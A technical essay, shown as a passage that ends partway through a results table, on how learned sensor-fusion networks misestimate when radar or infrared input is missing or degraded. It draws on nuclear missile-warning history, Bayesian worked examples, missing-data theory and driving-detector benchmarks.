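# How learned sensor-fusion models behave when radar or infrared input is missing or degraded

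## Two kinds of missile-warning sensor and how a network combines them

A learned sensor-fusion model is a neural network that combines data from several kinds of sensor into one estimate. Developers of self-driving cars use such models to merge camera images with radar and laser returns, and medical researchers use them to merge different kinds of scan. Engineers call each kind of data a modality. Fusion works well when every modality is present, because one sensor often makes up for another's weakness. For example, radar measures distance better than a camera but captures less detail. If ice covers the camera or a hospital skips a scan, a network built for the full set of inputs still produces an estimate. Experiments, mostly on driving data, medical images and systems that answer questions about pictures, show that this estimate can be wrong with nothing in it to indicate the error.

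That sort of error could matter enormously in missile warning. Nuclear-armed states use two modalities, infrared satellites and ground radars, to look for incoming missiles, and wars and accidents can disable either one. The effect of losing one depends on how the two kinds of data are combined, which depends in turn on what each sensor can detect.

### Plume and object

A ballistic missile burns its motors only at the start of its flight, for roughly three to five minutes if it is an intercontinental missile, and coasts the rest of the way. While the motors burn, the exhaust plume is bright in the infrared. Warning satellites detect the plume against the Earth behind it and are designed to locate the launch site within seconds, according to TIME's *What If Hawaii's False Missile Alert Had Been Real?*. When the motors stop, the plume disappears, and the satellites lose most of what they can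 detect. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a US Space Force directive, accordingly tasks satellite crews with detecting missiles mainly during powered flight.

The United States launched its first four satellites of this type between 1970 and 1973 and began launching their replacements in 2011, according to *A study on Situational Awareness and Strategic Stability*, a project of the Washington think tank CSIS. Russian satellites use the same physics. The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, a Russian research group, described their coverage as narrower than that of the American satellites and focused on the areas from which US missiles would most likely be launched.

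A ground radar sends out radio pulses and times their echoes off a missile or warhead, whether or not a motor is still burning. A series of echoes gives the object's position and speed, from which a computer can project its path to a point of impact. Because the pulses travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth curves, the radar can't detect an object until it rises above the line that grazes the ground at the radar site, which the diagrams in Postol (2022) mark as the radar horizon. This line is about 300 km above the ground at 2,000 km from the radar, and about 670 km above it at 3,000 km. A missile launched thousands of kilometres away has therefore usually burned out before any radar on the defender's soil can detect it.

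The two sensors therefore detect an attack in sequence. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes the order they expected in a Soviet attack. Satellites would detect every launch almost at once. Coastal radars would pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and the northern radars would pick up intercontinental missiles, which fly for about thirty minutes, several minutes after that. Early in a long-range attack, the network would therefore have only infrared data.

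### Why two kinds of physics

Infrared satellites and radars have different sources of false alarms. Hart and Goldwater said that the satellites compare what they detect with infrared signatures from earlier Soviet launches, and that other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground can produce similar signatures. Operators cannot just lower the sensitivity, because they would miss real launches. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo picked up a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit, and the system generated a report of a launch and an impact. A spent rocket body has no burning motor, so a satellite would have detected no launch plume to match the radar's report.

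Dual phenomenology is the practice of confirming an attack with two sensor types that rely on different physics, so that a single problem is less likely to cause false alarms in both. Suppose each type has a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising a false alarm on a given day, and the causes are unrelated. The chance that both do so on the same day is then one in a million. If the sensors shared a weakness, such as two infrared satellites being dazzled by the same glare, the probabilities could not simply be multiplied, and the second report would add little.

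Requiring both sensor types to agree makes a network miss more launches. If each type detects 95 launches in 100, again independently, a rule that requires both reports catches only about 90, whereas a rule that accepts either catches more than 99. *Bolt Out of the Blue*, a 2018 War on the Rocks article by a naval officer and a specialist in detecting nuclear explosions, criticises a related system for the same reason. It argues that when ground software requires several nuclear-detonation sensors to agree, it is less likely to report a real explosion, and the military must field more sensors to compensate. American strategic warning accepts some of this loss of detection. Space Operations Command describes the satellites and the radars as "separate and distinct systems" and holds that satellite output cannot by itself provide unambiguous strategic warning.

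Combining sensors that rely on different physics protects only against errors that start in the sensors. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences that officers called between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four events went up to the next level, a threat assessment conference. One was the Mount Hebo radar report and one was a real Soviet exercise launch. The other two began in the computers and communications equipment beyond the sensors. In November 1979, someone inadvertently fed simulated attack data into the warning computer. In June 1980, a faulty chip in the equipment that formatted outgoing messages randomly replaced zeros with twos in the field for the number of missiles launched, and bomber crews started their engines.

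The officers on duty in June 1980 worked out within minutes that the data were false. The false numbers came over the line from NORAD, the central warning command, but the satellites and coastal radars also fed the command posts directly, and those displays showed no missiles. The false numbers also differed between command posts and followed no pattern that an attack would produce. Because the separate reports were still available, the officers could check the combined report against them. Afterwards the Air Force told the duty officer at bomber headquarters to make that comparison, under most conditions, before sending crews to their aircraft.

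### How commanders learn that a sensor type is down

The best public account of how the United States keeps track of its own coverage is Strategic Command's instruction SI 534-16, dated September 2011, which the command released in redacted form in 2018. Hayes (2026) examines it in detail in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* and cautions that a newer version may have replaced it. The 21st Space Wing, an Air Force unit that ran warning radars, still cited the 2011 edition in *Maintenance Scheduling* (2017), so it was probably in force at least until then.

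Under the instruction, "warning coverage" means the system's ability to detect launches of land-based and submarine-based missiles with both sensor types. The manager of each type first rates that type alone, by the share of a defined threat area that it covers:

| Rating | Share of the threat area covered |
|---|---|
| Red | below 25 percent |
| Yellow | 25 to 74.9 percent |
| Green | 75 percent or more |

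Warning coverage then draws on both the infrared and radar ratings, but Hayes quotes no formula for merging the two colours into one. If outages cut radar coverage from 90 percent of the area to 20 percent, the radar rating drops from green to red while infrared stays green. A reader of both ratings then knows that radar will not confirm infrared detections over most of the area. The scale is coarse, because green allows a quarter of the area to go without coverage and the colour does not show which quarter.

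The 21st Space Wing also required its individual radar sites to report their red, yellow or green status to the controlling agency within set times. If planned work would keep a site from returning to operation within two minutes, the site had to schedule it and then ask for approval thirty minutes and again five minutes beforehand. The wing's first scheduling priority was full missile-warning coverage. For unplanned losses, the passage of SI 534-16 that Hayes quotes, which applies to the separate network that warns troops of short-range missiles, requires operators to immediately report any change in status that will last more than two minutes, with its cause and the expected time of return.

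In the system these documents describe, commanders learn through a separate channel when a type of sensor is lost. The weak point is an unnoticed loss, because a sensor that sends stale or false data keeps its green rating until somebody finds the fault.

### Inside a learned fusion model

Suppose a neural network combines the infrared and radar data. Hayes has no doubt that AI applications of some kind now supplement the American system, but he does not identify any, and this example is a generic network of the sort researchers build for cars and scanners.

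The network has an encoder for each modality. The infrared encoder takes a stack of images, represented as a large array of brightness values, and passes it through layers of multiplication and addition to produce a shorter list of numbers, perhaps a few hundred. This list summarizes the images in a way that is useful for the task, and training determines what each number represents. The radar encoder does the same with range, direction and speed. We call the infrared list h₁ and the radar list h₂.

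A combining layer then joins the lists. In the simplest design, it places h₁ and h₂ end to end and multiplies the result by a table of weights, so every number it produces can depend on both sensors. Fusion is useful because this layer can represent relations between the two sensors' readings, such as a radar track that starts where a plume ended.

Last comes the output. The network computes one score for each possible answer, here "launch" and "no launch", and turns the scores into probabilities. The usual formula, the softmax, is

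pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where sₖ is the score for answer k and the sum runs over all the answers. The probabilities always add up to one. A network with two possible answers must divide the whole of its probability between them, and "the evidence is insufficient" gets no share unless the designers made it one of the answers.

Training sets all the weights. Engineers collect many examples with known answers, run each through the network, and measure the error as −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the right answer. An algorithm slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the average error, and repeats this many thousands of times.

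A network's confidence is the probability it assigns to its top-ranked answer. The network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 900 of 1,000 answers given at 90 percent confidence are correct. To measure calibration, researchers sort test cases into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases in its band. The result, called the expected calibration error, applies only to the kinds of cases in the test set. If both sensors were working in every test case, a low error is no evidence that the network is well calibrated when one sensor is down.

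### One number in place of two reports

The alternative to a fusion network is a rule that applies a separate threshold to each sensor type and triggers action, automatically or through an officer, only when both thresholds are met. This discards information about the strength of each signal. Suppose a faint plume and a faint radar track each raise the odds of a launch thirtyfold, but both fall just short of their thresholds. Under the rule, neither signal would count. A network that weighs them together could multiply the odds by 900, provided the causes of error are independent, and it could do so sooner than two stations that each wait for a clear signal.

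Dual phenomenology keeps the infrared and radar reports separate. If the radar is down, an officer who needs confirmation from both can see that one report is missing. A fused probability does not show this, because a figure of 0.95 looks the same whether it came from two sensors or one. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, on Chinese nuclear policy, argues that the Chinese military's attempts to fuse data from multiple sensors compromise dual phenomenology. That seems too strong as a general verdict on fusion, learned or otherwise, because an operator could keep the separate reports on a display beside the fused figure, much as the bomber command had its direct sensor lines in 1980. The objection holds if the fused figure replaces the separate reports.

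### Why the missing case is undefined

A fusion network is a function of two inputs, so it cannot compute an output when one is missing. In practice, the software fills the gap with a substitute, such as an array of zeros, the last good frame, or an average of past data, and the network processes it exactly as it would process real data. If every training example included real data from both sensors, training never corrected the network's output for inputs containing a substitute.

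A toy network makes this concrete. Reduce each encoder's list to one number, 1 if its sensor detects a launch and 0 if it does not. Let the score for "launch" be a × infrared + b × radar − 3, and fix the score for "no launch" at zero. Suppose that in the training data the two sensors always agreed. Then any weights a and b that add up to 6 fit the data equally well, yet the results for a lost radar, with a zero in its place, are far apart:

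| Weights (a, b) | P(launch), both detect | P(launch), neither detects | P(launch), infrared detects, radar replaced by 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 6, 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0, 6 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The three networks are indistinguishable on complete pairs, and which one training produces depends on the starting weights and the details of the algorithm. The value substituted for a missing input matters just as much. With the same infrared evidence, the first network outputs 0.50 when the missing radar value is replaced with zero, 0.82 with a middling value of 0.5, and 0.95 with a repeat of an earlier frame in which the radar detected a launch.

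Real sensors sometimes disagree, and disagreements in the training data narrow the choice of weights. But the radar was working in those examples, so the network learns how to weigh a zero from a radar that detected nothing. It gives the same weight to a zero that stands for a failed radar.

Some newer designs don't need stand-in values for missing data. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, takes a variable-length list of items as input, so an engineer can leave out the radar items. But training set the network's weights with both radar and infrared items present. Without radar, the layers that relied on radar items combine only infrared items, in proportions that never occurred in training. The network still outputs probabilities that add up to one, as it does when both inputs are present.

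## What a missing sensor input is and how a correct estimate should respond

A fusion network that keeps producing probabilities after its radar data stop may still be correct. To judge its output, we need to know what probability the remaining evidence supports, which depends on the radar's state and what caused it.

### Four states of a sensor

Suppose we want to know whether missiles are flying towards a particular radar. A reporting radar works and has a track. A silent radar also works and covers the part of the sky where missiles would be, but it detects nothing there. A degraded radar sends data that are noisy, partial, stale or false, perhaps because an enemy is jamming it or a faulty link keeps delivering an old frame. A missing radar sends nothing.

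A working radar that detects nothing and a missing radar look the same on a display, because neither shows a track. If a working radar detects nothing where missiles would be in an attack, that is strong evidence that there are none. A missing radar provides no evidence about the sky, although its loss can be evidence of an attack.

Software can easily erase this difference, because each common stand-in for missing data resembles some other state of the radar:

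| Stand-in for the missing data | State that it resembles |
|---|---|
| Zeros | A working radar that detects nothing |
| Average of past data | A working radar on an ordinary day, which for a warning radar is also one that detects nothing |
| Last frame received | Whatever the radar was doing before it failed |
| Random noise | A degraded radar |

The same confusion arises in hospital records. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a regional healthcare provider whose records marked only 40.5 percent of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. According to public health data, the true share in the region was between 75.7 and 90.3 percent. Many patients were probably vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy or stadium, and the provider received no record of it. An unmarked record meant "not vaccinated" for some patients and "no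 information" for others, and the records did not show which.

A modality mask marks which sensor inputs are missing. In its simplest form, it is one extra input per modality, set to 1 if the data arrived and 0 if they did not. A radar value of zero with a mask of 1 then means the radar detected nothing, while the same value with a mask of 0 means the radar input is missing. A two-valued mask cannot mark data as degraded, however, so if a radar link keeps sending an old frame, its mask stays at 1.

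### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's infrared warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, followed by four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, suspected a false alarm and decided to wait for corroborating evidence before passing the warning up the chain of command. None arrived, because the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

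Ground radars were the obvious source of corroboration, and they had no tracks. An intercontinental missile stays below the horizon of the defender's radars for roughly the first ten minutes of its flight, so during that time the Soviet radars would have shown nothing whether or not five missiles were on their way. Once the missiles should have risen above the horizon, each further minute without a track was strong evidence that they did not exist.

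For judging whether the alarm was real, a working radar was equivalent to a missing one as long as any missiles would still have been below its horizon. A status board or modality mask would not show this, because both record only whether the sensor is working, and the radar was. To respond correctly, a fusion system would have to use the reported launch point and time to calculate when each radar should first be able to confirm the report. If Petrov had dismissed the alarm after two minutes only because the radars showed nothing, he would have been right by luck, since the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack.

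### Why data go missing

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin sorted missing data into three kinds by what makes them missing. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, Prost and Varoquaux, 2019) illustrates them with a survey of age and income in which some people leave out their income.

If the gaps have nothing to do with anybody's age or income, the incomes are missing completely at random. If older people are less willing to give their income, but everybody gives their age, the incomes are missing at random. The term is misleading because the gaps follow a pattern. It means that the recorded data, here the ages, fully account for that pattern. If rich people are less willing to give their income, the gaps depend on the missing values themselves, and the incomes are missing not at random.

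Sensor failures can produce all three kinds of missing data. A power supply that burns out on an arbitrary day leaves data missing completely at random. If operators shut a radar down in high winds, and the network also receives the wind speed, the radar data are missing at random. A sensor that cuts out whenever the signal exceeds its range leaves data missing not at random, because it loses its strongest readings. *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet, 2021) works through a case like this with a linear relation between input and outcome. There, the right value to fill in is the average of the readings above the cut-off, which can be far from the average of all readings.

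When a radar is lost in war, its data are also missing not at random. A country that intends to launch missiles has a reason to destroy the radars that would detect them first, so a radar is more likely to be missing when it would have had tracks to report. The infrared data don't fully account for this, because the enemy's intentions affect whether the radar survives, regardless of what the satellites have detected so far.

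Rubin's scheme was designed for estimating the parameters of a statistical model, and it gives no special role to the outcome that a forecaster wants to predict. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, supply that part. Their example is an emergency department that wants to predict serious brain injury from whether the patient takes blood-thinning drugs. Patients with a brain injury are often unable to list their medicines, so a blank in the medication field makes an injury more likely. There are then two different probabilities to estimate. Write Y for the outcome, X for the inputs that arrived and M for the pattern of present and missing inputs:

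- P(Y | X) uses only the values that arrived and ignores the fact that others are missing.
- P(Y | X, M) also uses that fact.

An estimate based only on the observed values equals one that also accounts for which inputs are missing only if the pattern of missing inputs gives no further information about the outcome. Catoire and colleagues point out that the pattern matters even when the data are complete, because a patient who can list their medicines is less likely to have a brain injury. Similarly, if attackers tend to destroy radars first, a radar that is still running is mild evidence against an attack.

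### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose the odds of a missile attack in a given period are 1 to 100,000. The infrared satellites and the radar each detect an attack with probability 0.9, and each raises a false alarm with probability 0.0009 when there is no attack. Their errors have unrelated causes.

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update the odds on new evidence:

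odds after = odds before × P(evidence | attack) / P(evidence | no attack)

The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio. For a report from either sensor, it is 0.9 / 0.0009, so a report multiplies the odds of an attack by 1,000. For silence, it is 0.1 / 0.9991, so silence multiplies the odds by about 0.1.

An infrared alarm therefore raises the odds of an attack from 1:100,000 to 1:100, a probability of about 1 percent. The probability is still low, even with such a good sensor, because false alarms far outnumber real ones. In 100,001 periods with one attack among them, the attack produces 0.9 alarms on average, and the 100,000 periods without an attack produce 90 false ones.

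The state of the radar then determines the rest:

| Radar after an infrared alarm | Multiplies the odds by | Odds of attack | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a track | 1,000 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Missing, for reasons unrelated to an attack | 1 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| Silent, with the missiles' path in view | 0.1 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Missing, and an attack makes the loss 20 times as likely | 20 | 1 to 5 | 17% |
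| Missing, and an attack makes the loss twice as likely | 2 | 1 to 50 | 2% |

In the second row, something like a local power cut has disabled the radar. Such a loss is just as likely with an attack as without one, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the infrared reading is the only evidence. In the fourth row, suppose that the radar goes missing in 1 percent of periods without an attack and 20 percent of periods with one. The network receives the same data in both rows, but the correct probability of an attack is 1 percent in the second and 17 percent in the fourth. These correspond to the two probabilities that Catoire and colleagues distinguish, one that ignores the loss and one that uses it.

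The last row allows for a conventional war, which destroys radars whether or not nuclear missiles follow, so losing a radar is much weaker evidence of a nuclear attack. But the same war would probably also make a nuclear attack more likely before any sensor reported. If it raised the starting odds to 1 in 10,000, the infrared alarm and a radar loss twice as likely in a nuclear attack as without one would bring the estimate back to 17 percent. The 20 and the 2 have to come from judgement about what an attacker would do. Nobody can measure them, because no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another.

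The same rule covers degraded sensors, which the table leaves out. If jamming cuts the radar's chance of detecting an attack to 0.5 and raises its false-alarm probability to 0.05, a track multiplies the odds by only 10, and silence by about 0.53. After an infrared alarm, the probability of attack is then about 9 percent with a track and 0.5 percent without. Both probabilities are closer to the 1 percent for a missing radar than they were with a working one. If the jamming were so heavy that the radar reported tracks equally often with and without an attack, the likelihood ratio would be 1 for both a track and silence, and the estimate would be the same as for a missing radar.

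The same reasoning applies to Petrov's problem. Right after the infrared alarm, any missiles would still be out of the radar's view, so an empty radar screen has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability of an attack stays at 1 percent. If there is an even chance that any missiles would have risen above the horizon, the ratio is about 0.55. It falls to 0.1 only when they would certainly be in view.

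The answers of 91 percent and 0.1 percent assume that a working radar is not evidence for or against an attack. If an attack raises the chance of losing the radar from 1 percent to 20 percent, as in the figures above, a working radar multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.80 / 0.99, or about 0.8. The 91 percent becomes 89 percent, and the 0.1 percent becomes 0.08 percent. The correction is small because most radars survive with or without an attack. Losing the radar would change the odds much more, because losses are rare without an attack.

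A correct estimate can become more confident when it loses a sensor. In the example, when there is both an infrared alarm and a radar track, the top answer is "attack", at 91 percent. If the radar is missing for reasons unrelated to whether there is an attack, the top answer becomes "no attack", at 99 percent. This conflicts with a rule that *Calibrating Multimodal Learning* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes for fusion networks, that a trustworthy classifier's confidence should never increase when it loses a modality, because less information should mean more uncertainty.

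Bayes' rule guarantees only that losing an input cannot increase confidence on average. After an infrared alarm, the radar would be silent about 99 times in 100, and confidence in "no attack" would then be 99.9 percent. Average confidence over both possible radar readings is 99.8 percent, compared with 99.0 percent without the radar. A rise in confidence after an input is lost is a reasonable warning sign across a large set of test cases, but it can be correct in any one case.

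### What a model can learn from incomplete data

A learned model has to estimate these probabilities from examples. A learning method is consistent if its error falls to the lowest achievable level as the number of examples grows without limit. With missing data, reaching that level requires a different predictor for every pattern of present and missing inputs. Two modalities have four patterns (both present, infrared only, radar only, and neither), and twenty separate sensors have more than a million.

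Josse and colleagues show that the simplest fix for a missing input, replacing it with its average, can predict badly even when values are missing completely at random. Suppose an input X is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the outcome is X² plus zero-mean noise. A model trained on complete examples learns to square its input. If X is missing and is replaced with its average, ½, the model predicts ¼, but the correct prediction is the average of X², which is ⅓. The error arises because squaring is nonlinear, and most networks are far more nonlinear than that.

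One remedy is multiple imputation, which draws many plausible values for the missing input based on the inputs that did arrive, runs the model on each and averages the predictions. Josse and colleagues prove that this gives the correct answer if the data are missing at random, the original model is correct for complete data and the plausible values come from the right distribution. In the radar example, a working radar would report a track after about 1 percent of infrared alarms, and the model's estimate would then be 91 percent. Otherwise the radar would be silent and the estimate would be 0.1 percent. The weighted average is 1 percent, which is correct for a radar missing for unrelated reasons.

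Averaging over radar readings cannot produce the 17 percent. Josse and colleagues give a simple example of this failure, in which the outcome is X when X is present and 3X when X is missing. With the same X as before, the correct estimate when X is missing is 3/2, but filling in the average gives 1/2. Drawing many plausible values of X does not help, because the error isn't in the guess about X. The model needs a signal that the input is missing, and Josse and colleagues recommend adding the mask as an input.

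A different approach is to train the model on data with gaps, filling every missing value with the same constant, and to use that constant in operation. Josse and colleagues prove that this is consistent when the value is missing at random and the learning method is flexible enough to approximate any relation, given enough data. Constant filling distorts averages and correlations, which is why statistics textbooks warn against it, but the distortion is useful for prediction. If no real reading equals exactly 0.5, the model can learn that an input of 0.5 means "missing".

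Bertsimas and colleagues make this condition precise. Let η be the probability that the value is missing, and p the probability that it is present and happens to equal the fill-in value, both given the other inputs. When the model receives the fill-in value, the probability that the input was really missing is

α = η / (η + p)

If the value used to fill in for a missing input can also be a real reading, the best a model can do is mix the correct answers for the two cases, with weight α on the missing case and 1 − α on the real one. This mixture is right for a missing input only if α is 1 or the two answers are the same. So the fill-in value should never occur in real data, or the data should include a separate category for "missing".

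This condition matters a lot for warning sensors because the natural stand-in for a missing radar input is "no track", which is also by far the most common genuine reading. If the radar is missing in 1 percent of the training examples, α is only about 0.01. After an infrared alarm, even a perfect learner would then output about 0.1 percent whether the radar was missing or was working and reporting no track.

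On 41 datasets, Bertsimas and colleagues compared filling missing values with the most common category against treating "missing" as a separate category. When they generated the outcomes artificially, filling with the most common category lowered average accuracy by 0.03 to 0.06. On the 35 datasets that also had real outcomes, they found no significant difference. They suggest that limited data and less flexible models can outweigh the effect in practice. The theory therefore identifies possible errors but gives little indication of how much accuracy a model will lose on a particular problem.

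Many engineers nonetheless aim for fill-in values that are as realistic as possible. Ismkhan and Bouchahcia (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning for Missing Modalities in Multimodal Learning*, list sensor failures and communication errors among the causes of missing modalities. Their method sorts the training examples into clusters and fills a missing modality's list of numbers with values from a cluster that resembles the data present. The combining layer then receives a complete set, and its formula has no term showing which values were filled in. They report good scores on film and sentiment datasets, even with more than half of the inputs missing. According to Bertsimas and colleagues' argument, though, a more convincing substitute makes it harder for a model to detect that the input was missing. This matters little when the gaps are random, as they are in most benchmark tests, but it is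 a serious loss when the absence of an input is itself informative.

*What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) extends the guarantee to data missing for any reason, including data missing not at random. It proves that filling in and then training is consistent for almost every fill-in rule, provided the learner is powerful enough and has unlimited data. To see why, suppose each example has one infrared number and one radar number, so complete examples scatter across a plane. If a fixed rule fills in missing radar values, all the examples without radar fall on a single line. Complete examples almost never land exactly on that line, so a powerful learner can tell from an example's position whether its radar value is real.

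The correct answer can then jump at the line. With the numbers above and a fill-in value of zero, it might be 0.1 percent for a radar reading just above zero and 17 percent at exactly zero. Neural networks compute smooth functions, so they need a great many examples to approximate a sudden jump. Le Morvan and colleagues find that more accurate fill-in values don't remove the problem in general. Even if the software fills in the best estimate of the missing value, the function left to learn is usually still discontinuous. They recommend training the filling and the prediction together. Adding a mask should also help, because it moves the examples with a missing radar away from the complete ones, so the network no longer has to separate neighbouring points.

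Their proof assumes that the outcome depends on the complete inputs plus noise that averages to zero within each pattern of missing inputs. This assumption is doubtful when a radar is destroyed as part of an attack, because the loss would give information about the outcome even if the radar's missing reading were known. Training a separate model for each pattern avoids the problem. Catoire and colleagues cite a proof that this approach is consistent whatever causes the loss, but each model needs enough examples of its own pattern.

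### When the pattern of loss changes

Simple imputation is enough when the training data contain many gaps, the model is flexible, the same rule fills the gaps in training and in operation, and the model can distinguish filled-in values from measured ones. All of these results also require that inputs go missing in operation for the same reasons and at the same rates as in training.

Josse and colleagues state that a model trained only on complete data learns only the predictor for complete data, and that the theory does not cover the other patterns. Zhou and colleagues study what happens when the rates of missing data change, which they call missingness shift. In their example, a hospital could cause such a shift by adding a question about vaccination to its intake form. The share of patients marked as vaccinated would jump, even though nobody's health had changed.

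In one example, two sensors measure the same quantity. During training the first is almost always missing and the second almost always present, so the best linear model relies almost entirely on the second. In operation the first is almost always present and the second almost always missing. The model still gives almost no weight to the first sensor's good readings, so its predictions are no better than always guessing the average outcome.

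A second example shows a worse failure and is closer to how fusion is supposed to work. Let the outcome be 3 × A + B plus noise, where sensor B's reading is −3 × A plus some variation of its own. On complete data the two contributions of A cancel, much as one sensor might be used to subtract a background from another. If A goes missing and is replaced with zeros, the model still adds in B, but nothing cancels the −3 × A inside it. If A and each source of noise have a variance of 1, the model's average squared error is 10, compared with 2 for always guessing the average. Zhou and colleagues show that other weights can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

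Zhou and colleagues prove that if a model receives a mask showing which inputs are missing, the best predictor stays the same when the rates of missing inputs change. This holds as long as inputs go missing completely at random or in a way that depends only on inputs that are always present. A model that has learned the right answer for "infrared alarm, radar missing" can keep using it whether radars go missing once a year or once a day. A model may still need retraining if that combination was rare in its original training data.

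The condition fails in war. In peacetime data, radars go missing because of maintenance, storms and faulty parts, and the correct answer for "infrared alarm, radar missing" is 1 percent. If an enemy destroys radars before launching missiles, the correct answer for the same inputs and mask is 17 percent, but a model trained on peacetime data would still output 1 percent. Zhou and colleagues offer a correction for models without a mask, which compares how often each input is nonzero in the old and new data. But it assumes that the loss is random and needs a sample from the new conditions. At the start of a war, the losses would be deliberate and there would be hardly any such sample.

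Bayes' rule multiplies separate pieces of evidence, so designers could train the network to estimate the 1 percent, which ignores the reason for the loss, and keep the multiplier for the loss outside the network. Officers or a separate model would then have to choose between 1, 2 and 20 according to what else they knew about the crisis. The multiplier would still be a guess, but the people using the estimate could see it and change it.

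## Loss of accuracy that the output does not show

A silent failure is an error that cannot be detected from the output. In a fusion network, it can happen when some of the input data are lost but the estimate keeps its usual form. For example, a pedestrian detector outputs a list of boxes around the people it finds, each with a score. If a sensor cuts out and the detector finds nobody, it outputs an empty list, which is also the correct output for an empty street.

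Researchers find these errors by running networks on recorded data in which people have marked every object. A car on the road has no such labels, although a driver would probably notice if the detector reported nothing on a busy street. On almost every day in service, a missile-warning network would correctly report no incoming missiles, so the same report would look normal even when it was wrong.

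### Driving detectors without LiDAR

The clearest early demonstration came from research on self-driving cars, many of which combine cameras with LiDAR. LiDAR times laser pulses much as radar times radio pulses, and produces a cloud of points that marks the surfaces around the car. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022), researchers from Alibaba and Chinese universities altered two large sets of driving recordings, nuScenes and Waymo, to simulate seven kinds of sensor fault. They left the object labels unchanged, since a sensor fault doesn't move the objects. They tested three detectors that combine data from both sensors, one that uses only LiDAR and one that uses only cameras.

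The table gives their nuScenes results in mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones.

| Detector | Sensors | No fault | LiDAR covers only 120° | Half the objects return no LiDAR points | No LiDAR points at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 56.8 | 15.6 | 28.4 | 0 |
| PointAugmenting | Both | 46.9 | 13.3 | 21.3 | 0 |
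| MVX-Net | Both | 61.0 | 17.6 | 34.0 | 0 |
| TransFusion | Both | 66.9 | 20.3 | 34.6 | 0 |

The three fused detectors found no objects when they received no LiDAR points, although every camera image was intact. DETR3D, which uses only cameras, scored 34.9 on the same recordings. The fused detectors scored well below that even when the LiDAR still covered a third of the surroundings.

The test in which objects return no LiDAR points is based on a real rainy-day scene, where a LiDAR recorded almost no points from a black car while a white car beside it looked normal. To simulate this, the researchers gave each object an even chance of losing all its points. CenterPoint, which does not use cameras, kept 50 percent of its score. The fused detectors kept between 45 and 56 percent, so the camera images of the affected objects helped little.

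Stale data had a similar effect. TransFusion's score fell from 66.9 to 33.4 when half of the LiDAR frames were repeats of earlier ones, but only to 65.9 when half of the camera frames were repeats. It still scored 64.4 with every camera removed except the front one. The researchers attribute this to the cameras having contributed little in the first place. If a fused detector's score barely changes when it loses one sensor, the detector may depend almost entirely on the other sensor rather than be robust to the loss.

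One proposed minimum standard for fusion is that, if one sensor fails, the fused model should do no worse than a model that uses only the other sensor. None of the three fused detectors met this standard when the LiDAR failed.

### Separate streams for each sensor

The zeros were partly due to how engineers had connected the sensors. *BEVFusion* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2022), by a group that overlaps with the benchmark's, explains that the leading detectors used LiDAR points, or objects proposed from them, to look up parts of the camera images. The software projected a point onto an image, fetched the features there and added them to the point. Without points, it fetched nothing from the images, so the cameras could not contribute.

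In BEVFusion, one stream of layers turns the camera images into an overhead map of the surroundings, and a separate stream does the same with the LiDAR points. The camera stream therefore produces its map even when the LiDAR fails. Another module combines the two maps, and the last layers find objects in the result.

Liang and colleagues simulated a damaged LiDAR and trained the detectors further on data with the same fault. With LiDAR coverage cut to 120 degrees, BEVFusion scored 41.5 and TransFusion 21.0. A version that used only the LiDAR stream scored 19.0, so nearly all of the gain came from the cameras.

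BEVFusion's separate camera and LiDAR streams allow it to use camera data to make up for lost LiDAR points, but it made little use of this when trained only on complete data. In the test where half the objects return no LiDAR points, BEVFusion scored 40.8 after ordinary training, compared with 38.1 for TransFusion. After further training on data with that fault, BEVFusion scored 50.3 and TransFusion 37.2.

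Late fusion, a more conservative design, runs a complete detector for each sensor and merges only the finished results. The benchmark's researchers recommend it if networks that fuse earlier cannot meet their minimum standard. Late fusion keeps working with only one sensor and resembles dual phenomenology, in which each type of sensor reports separately. But it costs more to maintain, and engineers usually cannot train the whole system as one network.

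### Transformers with missing text

Transformers can leave out a missing input, so one might expect them to cope better. In *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?*, Ma, Ren and colleagues (2022) tested this with ViLT, a transformer that processes images and text together. They trained it on complete image-text pairs from three datasets covering film genres, types of food and hateful memes, then removed the text from 70 percent of the test examples and kept every image.

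| Dataset | Trained on both, tested on both | Trained on both, 30% of text left | Trained and tested on images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 55.3 | 31.2 | 35.0 |
| Food | 91.9 | 65.9 | 71.5 |
| Hateful memes | 70.2 | 60.2 | 56.3 |

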